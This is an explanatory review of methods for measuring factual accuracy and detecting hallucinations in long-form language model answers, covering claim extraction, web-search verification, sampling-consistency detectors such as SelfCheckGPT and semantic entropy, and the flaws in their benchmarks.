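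An average score can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong. A checker that wrongly accepts ten claims out of 100 and wrongly rejects ten others gets the score exactly right. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances, so they did not cancel out. A method that ranks models well may therefore be poor at identifying which sentences need correcting.

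The original pipeline split the text using a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired. Chiang and Lee (2024) note in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this makes the published results impossible to reproduce. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes an open-source version of the pipeline.

### SAFE: searching the web

One Wikipedia page rarely covers everything in a biography. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because Flaherty's page does not mention it, although the film's page supports it.

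In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses Google Search instead. A language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and discards those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query and uses the results to write a better one. By default, it makes five queries per claim and keeps the top three results from each. It then decides whether the collected results support the claim.

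SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims, according to The Decoder. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that Wei's team then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76, and that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotators. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be 72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%, or about 93%. The true figure is probably lower, since they may have made some of the same mistakes.

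The team called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The comparison was also uneven because the human labels came from the FActScore study, whose annotators had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. An annotator who correctly found no support in Wikipedia could therefore be judged wrong in the review.

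Zhao's team had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.77. The team compared their majority verdicts with those of three automatic methods. The team's own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search if Wikipedia does not support the claim.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
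|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and short extracts from web pages sometimes misled the model because they lacked context. The rate at which a checker agrees with people is hard to interpret when most claims are true. BAFE rated 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies as supported, and 90.5% in its 500-word ones. On a sample with a similar share of supported claims, a checker that accepted every claim would agree with people about as often as BAFE did.

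*EAVer* (2026) describes a cheaper system that uses one model for the whole job. The model splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each one and groups them by the person or thing they are about. It searches only for groups that contain a claim rated medium or low. This saves many searches, but a false claim that the model rates high can pass without any evidence. In the FActScore tests, ChatGPT inflated InstructGPT's score to nearly double when it judged claims from memory. Newer models have more factual knowledge, but the risk is greatest where the checker and the model under test learned the same mistake.

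### F1@K: giving credit for longer answers

GPT-4o's shorter biographies had higher precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Wei's team therefore added a measure of how much correct information an answer contains. If *S* of an answer's *N* claims have support, and a full answer should have *K* supported claims, then

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

The score is zero if no claim has support. The choice of K can change which answer wins:

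| Answer | Precision | F1@K when K = 10 | F1@K when K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 10 of 10 claims supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long: 30 of 40 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is never higher than the median number extracted. Under either definition, adding a few models that write long answers can raise K and lower the scores of models whose answers have not changed.

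Answer length can affect scores a lot. In Song's tests, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while a later version wrote about nine and scored 43.5. The team attributes the drop to the shorter answers. Whether the later version was worse depends on how much detail its users wanted.

### What counts as a claim

FActScore and SAFE are meant to turn everything in an answer into claims. Song's team found that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and opinions such as "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the building is not a museum, the last three claims are all false, so one mistake is counted three times.

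VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity needed to pick it out. The model is given each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts the claims. VeriScore found 0.03 claims per sentence in stories written by GPT-4 and 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

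However, VeriScore also leaves out many checkable claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested several methods, including their own, Claimify, on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They had GPT-4o divide each sentence into pieces of information, label each piece as checkable or not, and decide whether the extracted claims covered it.

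| Method | Claims extracted | Checkable pieces covered | Uncheckable pieces left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Claimify first removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the surrounding text shows that A makes solar panels and B saves water on farms, Claimify rewrites the sentence to say that AI has advanced renewable energy at A and sustainable agriculture at B. If readers would still disagree about the meaning, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and puts any inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity]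 has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids arbitrary verdicts but leaves vague writing unchecked, so an evaluator should report how many sentences the method dropped.

A grammatically complete claim may still lack the context needed to check it. In another of their examples, a podcast about electric vehicles features John Smith, who supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the electric vehicle context, so a search might find him opposing regulation of AI and lead to the wrong verdict. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency is easy to check, because only one court fits.

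Metropolitansky and Larson therefore tested whether adding all the missing context changed the verdict. With SAFE's search procedure, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12.5% of SAFE's, so more careful extraction helped only a little. In another 7.9% of cases, Claimify's claim passed both with and without the context, but the evidence found for the shorter version did not support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a John Miller who designs buildings, even though the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies.

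### How splitting and padding change the score

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It contains one claim about each state's ban, but also the claim that California exists. If only California had a ban, the sentence would score 0% as one claim, 50% as two, and 75% if the splitter added that each state exists. Finer splitting tends to raise the scores of partly wrong sentences because it separates the error from the rest.

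This matters less if the same splitter is used for every model. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced FActScore's splitting instructions with ones designed to produce smaller claims. The score for ordinary biographies by Mistral 7B, a small open model, barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.9%, but the score for biographies full of trivial statements fell from 83.0% to 75.9%. Scores from different splitters may therefore be comparable for ordinary text, but this can't be assumed for unusual text.

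Some claims also lose meaning when split. Song's team gives the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Keeping the claim whole preserves the connection, but long claims are harder to verify because few pages mention all the parts.

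Trivial and repeated claims are a more serious problem, especially if developers train models to raise the score. A biography that says "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect precision. Jiang's team trained Mistral 7B to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive, and scored them with and without a filter called Core:

| Mistral 7B biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
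|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

F1@K does not solve this problem, because 26 trivial claims count as much towards K as 26 useful ones. Core filters the claims before the checker sees them:

1. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous".
2. A model estimates the probability *p* that each claim in the answer is true, given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *p*, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6.
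3. Core chooses the claims with the highest total weight, with the rule that no chosen claim may entail another. It also uses entailment to limit claims that the splitter made up.
4. The checker judges only the chosen claims, and the score is the share with support.

A paraphrased fact therefore counts once. The filter also prevents a model from getting credit by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary splitting can give it 50%, whereas Core keeps the combined claim and gives it zero.

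Jiang's team tested how Core behaves instead of comparing it with human labels. In one test, the team put false claims into good biographies and then padded them with trivia. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core. The test shows that Core makes padding less effective at raising scores, but not that 49.6% is a more accurate score than 54.0% for the ordinary biographies.

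### True claims that add up to a false account

Checking claims separately can also miss an error in how they are combined. Chiang and Lee had Llama 2 write a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model gave the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the coach's death in 1970 as facts about one man. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed.

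The revised score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against only that page. If Hanley's group best matches the swimmer's page, the date of death counts as unsupported.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia. For each name, they gave the models five retrieved passages, which could be about different people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

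| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beat Tulu on the original score because it copied the passages accurately, but it was worse at distinguishing between the people. The names were chosen to cause confusion, so the drops would be smaller on ordinary requests. An automatic version of D-FActScore produced the same ranking but gave Llama 86.4%, eight points above its score from human evaluation.

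Grouping claims by person does not catch false connections between facts. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Splitting the sentence removes the "because", so both facts pass the check and the false connection goes unnoticed. Chiang and Lee do not solve this problem.

The order of events can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the date with John first, the date seems to have provoked the violence, although each event happened.

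Zheng's team built a benchmark of such accounts, called MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, shuffled them and wrote a new account in the shuffled order. A checker is given the original story and has to score the correct summary above the altered one. FActScore had an ROC-AUC of 50.5 out of 100, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once.

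The team's own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks both the individual claims and the order of the events. Its order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Suppose an account has four events and four descriptions, all supported, but two of the six event pairs are reversed. The order score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Events make up half the claims, so the final score is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.83, whereas FActScore would give 1.

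DoveScore reached 65.3, only one point more than the same GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, though it also shows which part of the account failed. Current models would probably do better at both tasks. But a stronger checker would not help FActScore if the order of events was already lost when the text was split. Evaluators who care about causes and sequences should check the whole text as well as the individual claims.

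### Facts that the answer leaves out

An answer can also mislead by leaving out important facts. F1@K can miss this because it rewards an answer for having enough facts, regardless of which ones they are. To measure what is missing, an evaluator needs a list of facts that the answer should have included. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build this list by retrieving documents about the question, extracting their facts and merging duplicates. A model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic.

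The method converts each fact's two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's importance. *Factual recall* is the share of listed facts that the answer covers. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all listed facts. Suppose the list for Eiffel has three facts: his company built the tower (rated 5 and 5), he was born in Dijon (3 and 3), and he was born in 1832 (3 and 3). Their importance scores are 2, 1 and 1. An answer that covers only the birthplace and year has a recall of 2/3, or 67%, but a weighted recall of 2/4, or 50%.

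Jafari's team tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three sets of questions. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The team also concludes that models generally have higher precision than recall. All six did on two of the sets, but on LongFact, a collection of questions on 38 topics, three had higher recall.

The absolute scores are harder to believe. GPT-4o-mini's precision on biographies was 13.3% and its recall was 9.1%. Zhao's team found precision above 90% for the larger GPT-4o on the same kind of task, and the difference between the models is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Jafari's pipeline accepted a claim only if the retrieved documents supported it, and the biography lists averaged only 11.4 facts, so there was probably too little evidence. The instructions for extracting facts also called for "new insights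 or something unusual about the topic". A sensible short biography would omit many such facts, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean the answer was bad.

### When the evidence is missing, wrong or contradictory

Thin evidence affects web searches too. Song's team had people read up to ten search results for each of 320 claims taken from model answers:

| Verdict from the search results | Claims | Share |
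|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Not settled, for lack of evidence | 128 | 40% |
| Not settled, because results conflicted | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore merges the last three groups into "unsupported", which makes up 45% of the claims. The search results contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims, so the 45% figure is not a rate of false statements. For example, one model wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Song's team searched extensively and found no evidence for or against this. A pipeline that reads short extracts from search results cannot settle the question, though a historian might.

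Conflicting results were rare in this sample, but the pipeline handles them crudely, and a true claim can fail because one of ten pages disputes it. It is harder to notice when a false claim passes because a source repeats it. Min's team examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found one case where Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong. One passage credited a film with winning its director a single debut award, and another credited it with several. All 30 claims had been rejected, so we can't tell from them how often errors in Wikipedia cause false claims to be accepted.

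An evaluator that ranks sources by reliability also needs a rule for when they disagree. BAFE ranks Wikipedia above Google, but it searches Google whenever Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, even if Wikipedia contradicts it. If Wikipedia gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened and a web page wrongly gives 1899, a claim with the wrong year can fail the Wikipedia check and then pass the Google check. If an outdated Wikipedia page supports a claim, BAFE doesn't look for a newer source. Searching Google only when Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts the claim could fix the first problem. The second needs a different rule for facts that change, such as who holds an office. Jafari's team leaves weighting sources by reliability to future work.

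Using a fixed set of sources makes results easier to reproduce, but the sources are more likely to be out of date. Wei's team designed LongFact for use with Google Search, whose results change from day to day. For consistency, *IUQ* (2026) instead used 50 LongFact questions whose subjects have their own Wikipedia pages and checked the answers against those pages. This is reasonable for comparing models on settled facts, but it excludes topics that Wikipedia covers poorly, where models probably make more mistakes.

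For disputed subjects, people may need to do part of the work by deciding which sources to trust as evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 political claims. It reports that the models struggled, but that giving them selected evidence could help.

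Expert labels can be wrong too, particularly for long research reports. University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes DeepFact-Bench, a benchmark whose labels can be challenged by a checker. A checker that disagrees with a label has to submit evidence, and the label may turn out to be ambiguous or incorrect. Like the corrections by Seo's team, this process can find only the mistakes that some checker disputes. It can miss an error, for example, when the checker and the expert both rely on the same outdated page.

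## Comparing an answer with other samples from the same model

Searching for evidence is slow and, for many claims, finds nothing useful. Some methods skip this search and instead ask the model the same question several times. A language model picks each token partly at random, so a second answer (another *sample*) usually differs from the first. If the training data covered a fact well, most samples should repeat it. Otherwise, several continuations may be about equally probable, and the samples will tend to disagree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is far more probable than "carpenter", but "John Smith is a" could continue in many ways.

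### SelfCheckGPT

The model first writes a main answer with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. It then writes 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main answer with every sample and gives the sentence a score, normally from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent). Manakul's team tried five ways of comparing:

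- *BERTScore*: find the most similar sentence in each sample, average the similarities and subtract the result from 1.
- *Questions*: write multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and count how often the samples lead to a different answer from the main text.
- *Word counts*: estimate each word's probability from how often it occurs in all the answers, and score the sentence by its least probable word. This score can exceed 1.
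- *Entailment*: use a small entailment model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence.
- *Prompt*: ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

For the entailment version, let z_e and z_c be the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction when it compares sentence r with sample Sⁿ. With N samples,

P(contradict | r, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)) and score = (1/N) × Σ P(contradict | r, Sⁿ).

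For the prompt version, xⁿ is 0 if the reply about sample n is "yes", 1 if it is "no" and 0.5 if it is anything else:

score = (1/N) × Σ xⁿ.

Suppose the main answer claims that Gustave Eiffel studied medicine. If 6 of the 20 samples support this and 14 do not, the prompt score is 14/20, or 0.7. The score is the same whether those 14 samples contradict the claim or never mention his studies, so a true but rarely mentioned detail can get a high score. The entailment version ignores the "neutral" label, and a sample that doesn't mention his studies may score near 0.5. If 4 samples contradict the claim (0.95 each), 10 don't mention his studies (0.5 each) and 6 support the claim (0.05 each), the entailment score is the average, 0.46.

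To test the method, the team had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies. Annotators labelled 40% of the 1,908 sentences as major inaccuracies, 33% as minor ones and 27% as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate had a kappa of 0.75. The last column below compares each passage's average score with the average of its human labels.

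| Method | AUC-PR, inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, accurate sentences | Correlation with people, passages (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | none |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
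| Prompt, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 | 85.9 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive given the base rate of 73.0. It also doesn't show how much a real source helps. Replacing the samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article raised the score by only 0.2 points, but raised the correlation with human judgments from 78.3 to 85.9. On a harder task, finding major inaccuracies in passages that were not wholly invented, the real paragraph raised AUC-PR from 53.2 to 65.3, against a base rate of 29.7. A reliable source is therefore the better choice when one is available, and Manakul's team offers sampling for the many cases where none is.

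The prompt version also takes a lot of computation. The passages average eight sentences, so checking one against 20 extra samples takes 160 comparisons. Four samples gave a correlation of 76.5, so most users could use fewer than 20. ChatGPT made the comparisons in these tests. When GPT-3 compared its own text with four samples, the correlation was 73.1. ChatGPT was probably better at comparing the texts, but it may also have used its own knowledge of the people described.

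### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. They do this to detect what they call *confabulations*, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D.

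The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. An entailment checker sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a group if the question asks for the capital of France.
3. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c. This comes from the model's token probabilities or, if those are unavailable, from the share of samples in the group.

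Suppose that when asked for the year the Eiffel Tower opened, a model answers 1889 six times, 1899 three times and 1887 once. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If the ten answers all use different words, an entropy that treats each wording as a separate answer is always ln 10, or 2.30:

| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
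|---|---|---|
| All mean 1889 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six mean 1889, three 1899, one 1887 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All mean 1899 | 2.30 | 0 |

Farquhar's team tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average ROC-AUC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its main answer was true gave 0.698. The scores cover all wrong answers, including those a model repeats every time, so semantic entropy is probably better at detecting errors that vary between samples than 0.790 suggests.

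Grouping the answers can cause false alarms. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers formed two groups and the model looked uncertain. Some questions also have several good answers, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A model asked to name a French city may answer Lyon in one sample and Nice in another, and both are correct.

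Semantic entropy also describes the whole set of samples for a question, not any particular answer. If nine of ten samples give 1889 and one gives 1899, the entropy is only 0.33, even if the main answer was 1899. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version would give that main answer a score of 0.9. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) includes a real case with a wrong main answer, correct samples and low entropy. A version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) has a similar weakness. It sorts 25 samples by whether they entail a given claim, contradict it or do neither, so a claim that all 25 contradict has an entropy of zero, the same as a claim that all 25 support. Anyone checking a specific statement also needs to know whether the samples agree with it.

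Longer texts need an extra step, because a resampled sentence may be about a person's career when the original was about their family. For 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people, Farquhar's team generated questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the team averaged the entropy of the answers across each claim's questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each one was likely to be true.

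### FactSelfCheck: scoring single facts

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) scores individual facts rather than whole sentences, so an editor can see which part of a sentence is doubtful. It breaks the main answer into facts with three parts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model first lists the people, things and relations in the answer, then uses the same lists to extract facts from each sample, so that matching facts have matching names. The simplest score for a fact is 1 minus the share of samples that contain it, so a fact found in 5 of 20 samples gets 0.75. In two other versions, a language model judges whether each sample supports the fact, using either the sample's extracted facts or its original text.

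A sentence's score can be the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. If a sentence gives Eiffel's birthplace (0.05), birth year (0.10) and supposed medical studies (0.90), the mean is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.90. The maximum worked better in the team's tests, as expected when one false fact makes a sentence inaccurate.

On the GPT-3 biographies, the version of FactSelfCheck that reads the original samples had an AUC-PR of 93.4 for single facts, compared with 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT. The comparison favours FactSelfCheck, because SelfCheckGPT's score for each fact was the average score of the sentences containing it. GPT-4o labelled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. On whole sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored slightly higher, 93.6 to 92.5.

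The extra detail did help with corrections. When GPT-4o tried to correct the biographies from memory, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. Even with the list of facts, 64% of the sentences were wrong, since knowing that a date is doubtful doesn't tell the model the correct date.

Sawczyn's team built a second test collection of answers to questions on many subjects. About 22% of its sentences are wrong, which is closer to ordinary use than the 73% in the biographies. The best FactSelfCheck version reached an AUC-PR of 48.5 there, compared with 46.9 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt version and 32.6 for its entailment version. The lower share of wrong sentences explains part of the drop from the biography scores, but probably not all of it, since the prompt version scored about 76% of the way from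 guessing to perfect on the biographies and about 32% on the new collection. Many of the GPT-3 errors in the biographies may have been unusually easy to catch, because 32 of the 238 passages were entirely invented.

### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to sampling is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, as in the last row of the Eiffel table, where ten wrong answers have an entropy of zero. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty* gives a real example. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", a model took "a third" to mean 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6, but the correct answer is two thirds. The samples repeated the mistake, so semantic entropy was 0.0. Farquhar's team acknowledges that its method does not help with errors learned from bad training data or with systematic failures of reasoning.

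How often a model repeats the same error depends on the questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions under several equivalent prompts, for example with the options in a different order. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 39% of the time on average. It changed its answer on 17% of the questions and gave the same answer every time on the other 83%. It can have been right every time on at most 39% of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 44%. Since it was wrong 61% of the time on average, these repeated errors made up at least 72% of its errors.

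Results on Med-HALT, a medical test, were more mixed. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat were both about 35% accurate, but Llama 3 changed its answer on 31% of the questions and Llama 2 on about 60%. By the same calculation, the minimum share of errors that were constant was 53% for Llama 3 but only about 8% for Llama 2. A sampling method would therefore have found far more inconsistency in Llama 2's answers, even though the two models had about the same error rate.

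Ganesh's team also tested four detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA, all four differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none differed significantly between right and wrong ones. On Med-HALT and a third benchmark, the SelfCheckGPT-style score did differ between right and wrong answers, so the team's conclusion that these techniques detect consistency and not correctness is too broad. Consistency is useful evidence of truth on some subjects and nearly useless on others, and a user may not know in advance which applies to a given question.

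In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied written answers from two open models, Gemma and Llama. They repeated each question with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did, they called the error a "confabulation" when the model never expressed doubt, and used a third category when it sometimes did, for example by saying "I don't know". Their use of "confabulation" nearly reverses Farquhar's, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

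The detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to confident errors, and they struggled most with errors that no rewording corrected. Users can already see when a model says it is unsure. If a benchmark counts such replies as hallucinations, a detector can do well on it while missing the errors that would mislead someone. Signals from inside the model were more informative about the persistent errors than its output was, but users of closed models usually can't see those signals.

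### Rewording the question or asking another model

Rewording a question sometimes exposes an error that a model makes repeatedly. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), a model answers that 3691 is not a prime number because it is divisible by 7 and 13. Ordinary self-checking misses the error because it finds the answer consistent. When the question is reworded, the same model correctly replies that the only factors are 1 and 3691. A second model also answers the original question correctly. Comparing the first answer with either of these would flag a possible error.

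One rewording will often not be enough. In Kim's tests, rewording the question could correct some of the models' errors. For the typical question in that group, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. If each paraphrase independently has a 17% chance of success, ten of them have an 84% chance of producing at least one right answer. A wrong answer that differs from the original would also reveal a problem. But if the model gets a question wrong in every form, rewording can't produce the right answer.

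A second model may know what the first does not. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that methods using only one model's samples are already close to the best performance such samples allow, and that a second model can improve on it. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × disagreement among the model's own samples + λ × disagreement with the second model's samples,

where λ sets the weight of the second model. In the fraction example, disagreement among the samples is 0. If the second model gives the correct answer every time, disagreement between the models is 1, and with λ at 0.5 the score rises from 0 to 0.5.

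Comparing answers with a second model can still fail when both models learned the same misconception, and disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a two-stage method that begins with self-consistency and then compares models. If such a system queries the second model only when the first model's samples disagree, it saves money but misses any error that the first model repeats in every sample.

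### Inflated test results

Some published results overstated how well these detectors work because software had labelled the answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. Valjakka's team also noted that such a rule can reject a correct answer that contains more than the short reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect by grading the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B twice, once with a rule that called an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On 200 answers, many chosen because the two methods disagreed, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14.

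| Detector, answers by Mistral 7B | Average ROC-AUC, ROUGE labels | Average ROC-AUC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore (from internal activations) | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The largest drop was for perplexity on one set of questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the original figure, the drop is 31%, but it removed most of the detector's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Semantic entropy fell less, and its average on Llama's answers rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76.

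Answer length explains much of the inflation. A long answer shares only a small part of its words with a short reference, so answers of more than 100 tokens nearly always failed the ROUGE rule, even when they were correct. A detector that responds to length therefore tends to match the faulty labels. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Duplicating the sentences in Mistral's answers also raised one ROC-AUC from 0.852 to 0.964.

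Even with the better labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers predicted errors with an ROC-AUC of 0.71, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. A new detector should therefore have to beat a simple length count. GPT-4o-mini's labels are also a problem because the paper counts refusals as hallucinations, and Kim's results suggest that detectors catch expressed uncertainty more easily than confident errors.

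### Tests on newer models

Newer models often make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, so a detector whose recall for true and false claims stays the same will have lower precision when it flags false claims in their answers. But the improvement is not uniform. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named. The best model in an earlier study of 2024 models had also invented 3.6%.

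In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families by how often their samples agreed. Confidence is well *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time. The usual method picks the most common answer and uses its share of the same samples as the confidence, which exaggerates agreement. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, because most sets split unevenly by chance. The team corrects this by choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another, where the expected share in this example is 50%.

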